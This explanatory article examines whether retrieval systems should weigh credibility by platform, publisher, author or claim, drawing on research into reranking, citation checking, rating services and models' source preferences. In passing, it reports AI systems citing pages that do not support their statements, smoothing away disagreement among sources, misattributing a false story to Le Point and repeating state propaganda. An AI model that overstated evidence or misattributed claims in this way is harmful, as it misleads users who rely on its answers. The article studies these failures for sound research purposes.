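# Should retrieval systems judge credibility by platform, publisher or individual author?

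## What does it mean for a retrieval system to judge credibility?

A retrieval system is software that finds documents for a query and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model answer from material that is newer or more specialised than its training data. The model also receives whatever else the search finds, which on the open web may be an official notice, a news report, a shop's blog or a stranger's newsletter. A system judges credibility when a document's origin, or the soundness of its claims, affects how much that document influences the answer.

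The basic design of a retrieval system has no step for judging credibility. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this design. A retriever compares the query with the documents in a database and keeps the few that are most similar to it, and the model writes a response from the query and those documents. Similarity here means closeness of meaning, which most systems compute by turning each text into a long list of numbers and comparing the lists. The comparison doesn't consider who wrote the text, so a false page about a vaccine can be as similar to a question about that vaccine as a clinical guideline is.

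### From query to answer

Commercial web search for language models follows the same outline. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude models, describes a process in which the model first decides whether the question needs a search. The service then runs the search and returns results, sometimes more than once, and the model writes an answer with citations. Each result includes the page's address, title, age and content. It has no field for author or credibility, so the model has to infer a source's credibility from the address and the text. Developers and researchers have found four places in this sequence where they can improve on that.

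A retrieval system can judge credibility before it searches, by excluding some sources altogether. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a filter that lets developers allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100. Its example, a question about a diabetes drug, allows the World Health Organization, two US health agencies and two databases of medical research, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Exclusion is easy to apply and predictable, but it loses any good pages on blocked domains, and a list of allowed domains shuts out every good source that nobody thought to add.

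Reranking is a gentler method that reorders the retrieved documents before the model reads them, so a doubtful source moves down the list and may be left out. This only makes a difference if the system fetches more documents than it needs. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) fetch three times as many as they keep. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) uses past performance first to choose which collections to search and then to rerank the results. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much reliability counts in the final order.

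A third option is to leave the documents where they are and label their credibility for the model. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document as high, medium or low credibility. The models of that time made little use of the labels until the researchers trained them to. On questions where the search results included fabricated news stories, a small Mistral model scored 0.315 with labels alone, and a Mistral model trained to use labels scored 0.613. *CrEst* (2025) describes another method, in which a developer with access to the model's internals uses credibility scores to adjust its attention, the mechanism that governs how strongly each part of the input affects the output. OpenAI's documentation includes a less formal version of labelling, a sample prompt that tells the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research and health organisations but leaves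 it to work out which pages qualify.

The last opportunity to judge credibility comes after the model has written its answer. Careful weighting of sources earlier is wasted if the answer credits a trusted page with something the page does not contain, and this happens often. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the links cited by 14 models worked, whether the pages were on topic, and whether they supported the statements citing them. For frontier models, the links worked at least 94% of the time and the pages were on topic at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the statements 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

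Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, go further and check how an answer handles its sources as a group. Their check proceeds in six layers and stops at the first failure:

1. A central statement in the answer cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Those documents go back to at least two independent origins.
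4. The answer does not overlook a disagreement among the sources.
5. If the sources agree, the answer claims no more and no less than they jointly support; if they conflict, it tells the reader which source holds which view.
6. In a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, their dates and their internal consistency.

The third layer catches many problems. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed an automatic test of correctness, and found that 33.2% cited several addresses that led back to a single origin. Such citations look like corroboration but are not, because corroboration is agreement on a claim between sources that did not copy one another.

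Layers four to six matter because models tend to leave disagreement out of their answers. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) scored the conclusions of seven research systems from 1 to 5 by how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence in the cited documents. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers regard as materially misleading. So a system can retrieve a well-qualified dissenter's work, rank it high, and still leave the dissent out of its answer.

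### Platform, publisher, author and claim

All four interventions require a judgement about a platform, a publisher, an author or a claim. A *platform* is a service that hosts work by many people without editing it, such as Substack, Medium or YouTube. A *publisher* is the organisation or person who decides what appears under a name and is responsible for it. An *author* is the person who wrote a given text, whoever publishes or hosts it. A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false. When a newspaper posts a reporter's video on YouTube, the platform is YouTube, the publisher is the newspaper, the author is the reporter, and the video may contain dozens of claims. In a one-person newsletter, the publisher and the author are the same person.

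These levels fit an older division. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, trace research on credibility back to the early 1950s and note that judging it involves the source, the message, the medium and the recipient. The medium corresponds roughly to the platform and the message to the claim, while "source" covers both publisher and author. Engineers also use "source" loosely. Hwang and colleagues say that a source can be as small as one social media account or one politician's statements and as large as a news website, depending on the application. Their mathematics is the same in every case, but the choice of source determines who gets credit or blame for whose work.

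In practice most ratings attach to a domain, the web address under which a page sits, rather than directly to any of the four levels, because every search result has a domain. A newspaper's domain stands for a publisher, Substack's for a platform with many unrelated writers, and a scientist's personal site for one person. The filtering rules in Anthropic's *Server tools* documentation show how this affects what a developer can block. An entry for a domain covers all its subdomains, so a developer who blocks Substack's main domain also blocks every newsletter with an address under it. An entry for one subdomain covers only that subdomain, which on Substack means a single newsletter. The software handles both entries in the same way. A request may contain a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both, so a developer cannot block Substack and make an exception for one trusted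 writer there.

### Relevance, popularity and political leaning

Three other properties of a document are easy to confuse with credibility, most commonly relevance. In *Look before you leap*, an essay on teaching people to check sources, Caulfield gives the example of someone who searches for vitamin K and eczema and lands on the blog of a company that sells skin cream. He argues that what people call an unreliable result here is usually the wrong *kind* of result. The query did not show whether the person wanted to shop, read research or hear from other patients, so the search engine returned a mixture. That is a fair account of many bad searches, but a company blog that exaggerates what its cream can do is also unreliable, and a more precise query would not change that.

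Some systems combine relevance and credibility in a single label. Pan and colleagues rated each document on its relevance, its age and the reliability of its source, then used the lowest rating as the label. A "low" label therefore doesn't distinguish an unreliable source from a reliable one on another subject. Scoring authority separately from relevance can improve accuracy. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had models answer 120 yes/no questions, with ten web pages for each question. The model Qwen3-14B got 58% right with all ten pages, 52% when it kept only the page it scored as most relevant, and 77% when it kept only the page whose address it scored as most authoritative. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and deliberately mixed sites of high and low authority, so the gain on everyday questions may well be smaller.

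Popularity is an unreliable substitute for credibility, even though a computer can count it. Yao and colleagues measured authority using PageRank, which is based on how many links a site receives from other well-linked sites, and they report where this measure fails. The website of Xinjiang's education department has a PageRank of 2 on a scale from 0 to 9 because few sites link to it, yet it is the definitive source on the department's own rules. Fame can also lead to too high a rating. Qwen3-32B gave Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum open to anyone, a 6 on the same scale. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested tended to favor the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers.

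A newspaper can be accurate or careless whatever its political slant. Because real outlets carry political associations, Schuster and colleagues invented theirs, attaching ordinary newspaper names to fictional towns, so that a model's bias for or against an actual paper could not affect the result. A working retrieval system has to deal with real outlets, and a rating that is presented as a measure of accuracy but marks an outlet down for its opinions would introduce an error into every answer that uses it.

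### Two calculations

A credibility weight is a number that raises or lowers a document's influence on the answer because of where it comes from. The simplest way to use one is to multiply:

score = similarity × source weight

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon apply this formula to health documents. They weight peer-reviewed work at 0.95, government pages at 0.90, established news at 0.75, blogs at 0.50 and AI-generated text at 0.30. If a blog post has a similarity of 0.90 to the question and a government page has 0.60, the blog post ranks first on similarity alone. With the weights, the government page ranks first, because it scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 and the blog post scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45.

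The formula penalizes blog posts more than it appears to. Similarity on this measure cannot exceed 1, so no blog post can score above 0.50, and any government page with a similarity above about 0.56 will outrank every blog post. The researchers describe their weights as assumptions about the health domain and did not learn them from data. Experiments with publisher ratings can test whether such weights improve answers.

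Reranking settles what the model reads. It does not settle what to believe when two documents contradict each other, and for that the natural tool is the odds form of Bayes' rule. Take a yes/no question on which, before reading anything, both answers are equally likely. One source is right 90% of the time and answers yes. Another is right 60% of the time and answers no. If the true answer is yes, the first source had a 90% chance of answering as it did; if the true answer is no, it had a 10% chance. Its answer therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. By the same reasoning the second source's answer divides them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The result is

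odds of yes = 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1

or a probability of about 86%. Had the two sources agreed, the odds would have been 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1. A source that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1 and might as well be silent.

A credibility weight and a rate of accuracy are thus different quantities, even when they look alike. If 0.9 and 0.6 are used as weights in the first formula, two equally similar documents score 1.5 to 1, but if the same numbers are treated as accuracies, the odds are 6 to 1. The second rule requires an estimate of each source's track record, the share of its checked past claims that proved correct, and many sources have no such record.

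The rule also assumes that the sources err independently. Six independent sources that are each right 60% of the time would together outweigh the one that is right 90% of the time, since 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4, which is more than 9. Six copies of one such source should count once. Hwang and colleagues use a simpler, related method, a vote in which the system gets an answer from each source separately and adds up the weights behind each answer. On a yes/no question, their scaling gives the 90% source a weight of 0.8 and a 60% source a weight of 0.2, so five 60% sources can outvote the 90% source, even if they are all copies of one source.

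### The town's water

The rest of the discussion uses one example. After a fire, a user asks whether a town's water is safe to drink. The retrieval system finds four documents: the water utility's notice that the water is safe, a newspaper story that repeats the notice, a Substack post by a named hydrologist who disagrees, and an anonymous Substack post that also warns people not to drink the water.

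A system that judges by platform gives the hydrologist and the anonymous writer the same weight, because Substack hosts both. The utility and the newspaper run their own sites, so the system has no platform to judge and has to use the publisher instead.

A system that judges by publisher considers who is accountable for each text. The utility is responsible for the water and has the test results, but it also has an interest in reassuring its customers. The newspaper has a history of corrections and perhaps a rating from an outside body. The publisher of each Substack post is the person who writes it.

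A system that judges individual authors would look at the hydrologist's training, including whether it covers drinking water, and at how accurate their earlier public statements were. It could do the same for the reporter. It would find nothing on the anonymous writer, and probably no individual name on the utility's notice.

A system that judges claims would break "the water is safe" into checkable statements about which contaminants the utility tested for, where and when it took the samples, and which legal limit it applied. It would then check whether the hydrologist disputes any of these statements, and trace where each document got its information. There are two documents on each side, but "safe" has only one original source because the newspaper only repeats the utility. "Unsafe" has two only if the anonymous writer did not get the warning from the hydrologist.

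## Which sources do AI systems already favour?

A retrieval system that uses a language model favours some sources over others even if it has no rule for weighing them. The model learns from its training text which kinds of source people treat as reliable, and this affects how it uses the pages a search returns. A developer who adds a credibility scheme is therefore changing an existing weighting of sources.

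### Experiments with invented sources

Real sources publish different things, so it is hard to tell whether a model favours a newspaper or just that newspaper's articles. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the sources and the facts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and asked a model which detail was right. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families.

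Their measure of preference is a difference between two probabilities. The researchers showed the model both tables without sources and recorded the probability it gave to answer A. Then they added the sources and recorded it again:

source preference = P(A, with source x behind A and source y behind B) − P(A, with no sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when no sources are shown, and 60% when A is attributed to a government agency and answer B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for a particular date or name. Showing each pair of answers in both orders accounts for models' tendency to choose an answer because of its position.

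All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users tied for last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Forcing a model to choose might exaggerate this order, so the researchers also ran the test with the option to say that the question can't be answered. Most models still picked a side most of the time, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same order.

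Most models only slightly favoured a person with an academic title over one without, and age and gender had similarly weak effects. In the example of the town's water, models like these would initially favour the utility and the newspaper, and adding "Dr" to the hydrologist's name would hardly change that. But a title gives little information about expertise, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a description of the hydrologist's work on drinking water.

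Asking a model which source it finds more credible is an unreliable way to discover these preferences. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to that question with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. The stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

### The effect of repetition

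Models no longer favour government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals when the weaker source appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two copies of a conflicting table, each from a different social media user. Every model favoured the social media answer, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points from the original conflict.

The models responded to repeated text, and barely to the number of people providing it. Two users might deserve more weight than one, so the researchers tested the number of people separately from the number of copies. Naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. The shift was 30.0 points when the researchers printed one user's table twice.

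This is a serious weakness in a retrieval system, because searches often return several copies of one text. It can also favour an institution. A model with this bias would give more weight to the utility's notice because the newspaper repeats it.

Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original order. Further training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, unchanged and trained a second copy to imitate it, using this quantity as the error to minimise:

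error = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the trained copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the copy when a repeated table changes its answer.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt about credibility added. When those two conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. When a government agency conflicted with an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, but the preference for government also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5. These improvements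 are large, but they were measured in one small model that chose between tidy tables without reasoning step by step. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also work in such a simple setting. Duplicates are harder to identify on the open web.

### Experiments with real names

Recognising a type of source, such as a government agency, is easier than comparing the authority of real websites. Yao and colleagues tested the harder skill. They defined authority as something a source has before anyone reads a particular document. For 10,000 web domains they measured it with PageRank, and for 22,000 basketball players, films and songs they counted the Wikipedia language editions that have an article on each. They asked three Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models to sort lists by authority.

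The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did best on well-known subjects. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true order and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.90 for films, 0.86 for players, 0.75 for domains and 0.53 for songs. It identified the higher-ranked of two domains about 99% of the time when they were more than five PageRank levels apart. When they were less than two levels apart, it was right about 36% of the time from the names alone and about 74% when it also saw text from the pages. However, page text lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.63 when it ranked ten domains at once. Models like this can tell a famous site from an obscure one, but they are much less reliable at comparing sites of similar standing.

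That ability is still useful, since keeping only the most authoritative page raised the accuracy of all five models, including Qwen3-14B, by 6 to 18 percentage points. But both measures rise with fame, and a competent hydrologist may have no Wikipedia article in any language. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can rate individual writers.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' preferences among real, named sources change with context. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the same content attributed to different sources. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and some of these were sensible. For example, the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine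 and 19% of the time for computer vision. Telling the models not to favour any news source did little, and sometimes strengthened the bias.

Khan and colleagues also found that a model can favour a publisher less when it is identified by its handle on a platform. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, but only 53% of the time when given its handle on X. The model evidently did not connect the handle with the service.

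Newer models behave similarly when they search for themselves. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. In each pair of results they compared, the better item met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. When a model picked only one item from a pair, it picked the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it disfavoured. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

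These experiments show what the models react to, although they measured choices between items rather than judgements of truth. Song and colleagues hid every sign of where the results came from, then restored the signs in stages. In nine of the 11 models compared, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in preference. So the models' implicit ranking of sources, like most explicit ratings, seems to depend heavily on the domain.

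This preference can start as a reasonable generalisation. Sites whose items met users' requirements more often also tended to score higher with the models. To see how such a preference forms, Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it had the better product in half of them, the models stayed close to 50%. The training rewarded only choosing the better product, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut. A model could learn to favour a newspaper's name over its evidence in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

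### What AI search products cite

A finished product adds a search engine and the company's instructions to the model, so its citations reflect more than the model's preferences. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It tested Google, Bing and six AI search engines on 55,936 queries, most of them trending searches or related questions from July and August 2025. The AI engines were ChatGPT with GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity Sonar, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search.

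The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 links on a traditional results page. Of the domains in the data, 37% appeared only in AI answers. When an AI engine and a traditional engine used the same domain, it was most often the one the traditional engine ranked first. Some of the preference in an AI answer may therefore come from the underlying search engine rather than the model.

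To compare credibility, Zhang and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets and other media on accuracy and political leaning. They rescaled the accuracy ratings to run from −10 to 10:

| Engine | Mean credibility | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 4.38 | 6.30 |
| Google AI Mode | 3.23 | 4.73 |
| Grok | 3.17 | 4.73 |
| Perplexity | 2.95 | 4.36 |
| Copilot | 2.79 | 4.36 |
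| Google | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ChatGPT | 2.48 | 3.08 |
| Gemini | 2.16 | −0.55 |

Four of the six AI engines rank between Google and Bing, so there is no general gap between AI and traditional search. The ranking depends on very few domains. Wikipedia makes up 32% of all rated citations and has a score of −0.9. Gemini comes last largely because 41% of its rated citations go to Wikipedia, so its rank doesn't show that its sources are poor if Wikipedia deserves a better score. Bing comes first partly because 28% of its rated links lead to Bing's own domain, which has a score of 6.3.

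All the AI engines except ChatGPT tended to cite less-visited sites than the traditional engines did. Among domains classed as news, the platform Medium most distinguished two of the AI engines from Bing. Pages from the AI engines were also somewhat easier to read. These correlations don't show that an engine chose a page because of its traffic or prose.

Domain ratings cannot show whether a product favours good publishers or good authors, but *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately. It graded 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. Each source was scored from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the author's accountability, the owner's accountability and the domain's reputation. The systems were Google Search, three search tools built for AI (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) and eight language models with web access: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini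 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar Pro.

GPT-5 had the best sources overall, and its advantage seems to have come mainly from its choice of institutions. It led the next-best system by 4.79 to 4.32 on owners and by 4.74 to 4.33 on domains, but only by 4.43 to 4.31 on authors. The domain score rewards an established reputation, so a careful new newsletter would do badly on it however good the writing was.

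The finer differences call for caution. A language model did the grading after being calibrated on 45 pages marked by two graduate students, and its scores on these three qualities differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.5 points on average. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third. GPT-5's lead on authors may mean nothing, though its lead on owners and domains is large enough to be interesting.

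Jin and colleagues suggest that AI systems do well by finding good pages that ordinary search ranks low. GPT-5 had the least overlap with Google's first five pages of results, and Tavily, which came last for quality, had the most, at 55%. The systems in between fit the pattern less well. Gemini 3 Pro shared only 21% of its sources with Google but came eighth for quality.

### Institutions without authors

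ChatGPT can rely heavily on institutions when answering health questions. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions on January 11, 2026, requested linked sources, and classified the 615 it gave. They counted 75.7% as institutional, including hospitals, government bodies, professional associations, journals, encyclopedias and news media. Ten organisations supplied more than half of all the citations, led by Wikipedia with 10.7%, Mayo Clinic with 9.9% and Cleveland Clinic with 9.8%. Wikipedia fits this group poorly because volunteers write it, and counting it as non-institutional would lower the institutional share to 65.0%.

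Jacques and colleagues found that 64.7% of these pages named no author, 28.3% gave partial author details, and 7.0% gave full details, meaning a name with credentials. They also found that 70.4% of the pages did not mention a medical review and 60.8% listed no references. Among government pages, only 13.4% mentioned a medical review.

Mayo Clinic is responsible for what it publishes, so a missing byline does not make its advice unreliable. But missing bylines limit how much a system can use author ratings. A rule that accepted only authors with stated credentials would exclude 93% of these sources, including many that a doctor would recommend.

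### How chatbots handle state propaganda

A list of citations doesn't show whether a product repeats false claims from a bad source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

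The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The search engines failed to challenge a false story more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The comparison with search is imperfect because a chatbot failed if its answer left the falsehood unchallenged, whereas a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

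NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots did not do better by avoiding state media. Much of the benefit seems to have come from how the models used the pages. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did, which may mean that bad sources still do harm, or that there were few other sources to find on those questions.

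A preference for established names can mislead a model. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

These results apply to questions in English. When NewsGuard asked about the same Taiwanese petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the false claim and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The results also don't establish a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, but it used different questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI audit in which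 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. That figure doesn't separate source selection from the other two criteria.

### What the companies say

AI companies describe their preferences in general terms. In response to the test, OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the spec, the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to give accurate and balanced information and to point out when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

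Under OpenAI's statement, a model should favour some sources over others, while under Anthropic's it should also tell the reader about a disagreement. In the example of the town's water, a model could follow OpenAI's statement by relying on the utility and leaving the hydrologist out. To follow Anthropic's, it would have to mention that a hydrologist disputes the notice. Neither statement specifies whether to judge reliability by site, publisher or author, so "reliable sources" could include the hydrologist's newsletter or exclude everything on Substack.

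## How well does a publisher's rating predict the accuracy of one article?

Several organisations have rated thousands of news publishers' sites, and a developer who wants a retrieval system to favour "reliable sources" can license or download their ratings. A developer who applies them to search results is assuming that an article from a well-rated publisher is more likely to be accurate than one from a poorly rated publisher, and by enough to matter. Raters mostly agree about which outlets are better, but the evidence that their ratings predict the accuracy of a single article is much weaker.

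### How raters score a publisher

NewsGuard employs journalists who score each site against nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives these points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
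| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none, and describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks it for comment. Senior editors review every rating before publication. NewsGuard calls the criteria apolitical, which its critics dispute.

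NewsGuard's score doesn't estimate how many of a site's articles are accurate. A site that publishes serious falsehoods fails the first criterion, and NewsGuard lists that failure as a reason to fail the second. A site that failed only those two would still score 60, which NewsGuard labels "credible with exceptions". Few sites can be in that position, because those that publish serious falsehoods usually leave them uncorrected, which loses further points. A site could also publish nothing false and still score 50 if it hid its owner, editor and writers, left its advertising unlabelled, mixed news with opinion and never issued a correction.

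Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Zhang and colleagues used to compare search engines, relies more on published fact checks. Its *Methodology* gives failed fact checks 40% of the weight in the factuality score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. They count an outlet's uncorrected failures over the past five years, up to ten, but do not divide by the number of articles it published, so four failures in 200,000 articles count the same as four in 400. An obscure site may also have a clean record because no fact-checker has looked at it.

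The organisation's overall credibility rating also rises with an outlet's traffic and age. A new outlet with few readers, the top factuality score and a clear left or right bias gets 5 points out of 10, which makes it "medium credibility". With heavy traffic and ten years of publishing, the same outlet would get 8 points and a "high" rating.

Ad Fontes Media, a company that publishes a chart of news outlets, builds its ratings from individual articles. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that at least three analysts, including one each from the political left, centre and right, score every article for reliability from 0 to 64. A written outlet's rating needs at least 15 scored articles, which staff choose partly for their prominence. Articles that score below 24 get extra weight in the outlet's average, and the weight increases as the score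 falls. Otero and colleagues argue that an outlet that misleads its readers a third of the time is terrible and deserves no credit for the rest. That is a sensible way to judge an outlet, but it deliberately puts the outlet's score below the average score of its articles.

### Agreement between raters

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of news site ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Three came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. The others were ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers, a research team's compilation of existing lists, and the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites even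 when their criteria differ.

Some of this agreement is repetition, because the Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated as having low credibility. But NewsGuard, Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers made their own assessments, and the general pattern doesn't depend on the Iffy index.

The researchers also produced a combined list of 11,520 domains. No rater had covered them all, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. They gave each domain the single score that best summarised the variation across the sets of ratings, and this score accounted for 68% of that variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, the *Chicago Tribune* 0.87, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. The list is useful for its coverage, but it relies heavily on estimates. Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, had rated only 3,216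 of the domains. The researchers made several versions of the completed data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most, so agreement within the combined list is weaker evidence than agreement among the original ratings.

Raters can agree on the order of outlets and still disagree on which ones to exclude. After Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on the same scale, NewsGuard's rating for the *Chicago Tribune* was 0.92 and the fact-checkers' was 0.58. A developer who excluded every outlet below 0.60 would therefore drop the *Tribune* only if they used the fact-checkers' ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

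### The accuracy of individual articles

Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, tested how well an outlet's label fits its articles. They used NewsGuard's ratings to divide outlets into credible and not credible, and a list from BuzzFeed to divide them into left and right. They took 250 articles published between February 1 and 10, 2018, from each of the four groups. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, checked the articles' claims against fact-checking sites, official documents and coverage in major newspapers.

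The researchers dropped articles that were not about US politics, had no political leaning or contained nothing they could verify. They also left CNN and NPR out of the comparison, because BuzzFeed's list placed both in the political centre. This left 662 articles:

| NewsGuard's view of the outlet | Accurate articles | Inaccurate articles | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 222 | 72 | 75.5% |
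| Not credible | 250 | 118 | 67.9% |

The outlet's label matched the article's in 340 cases (51.4%), which Park and colleagues describe as almost the same as flipping a coin. By contrast, the outlet's political leaning matched the article's 95% of the time.

The 51% figure comes from treating every article in a poorly rated outlet as false, which nothing in NewsGuard's method implies. Calling every article accurate, regardless of rating, would have been right 71% of the time. The figure also depends on the equal sampling, which gave poorly rated outlets 56% of the final set. If those outlets had supplied only 10% of the articles, with the same shares accurate, the match would have risen to 71% (0.9 × 75.5% + 0.1 × 32.1%), even though the ratings would be no more informative about any given article.

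The difference between the two rows better measures what a rating adds. Knowing that NewsGuard considered an outlet credible raised the chance that an article was accurate from 67.9% to 75.5%. That gain is small, and it is uncertain because the comparison included only 16 outlets.

Several features of the study may make the gap look smaller than it is. All 44 of the excluded articles from CNN and NPR were accurate, and including them would raise credible outlets' share of accurate articles to 78.7%. Dropping articles with no political leaning may have removed plain reporting, where well-rated outlets could be expected to do best. The study also defined "inaccurate" broadly. Of the 190 inaccurate articles, 169 mixed true and false content and only 21 were mostly false, so the results are weak evidence about outright fabrication. A few stories can dominate ten days of political news, and an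 outlet that handled one badly would look worse than usual. For these reasons, the study is better evidence about partisan coverage of US politics in early 2018 than about news in general.

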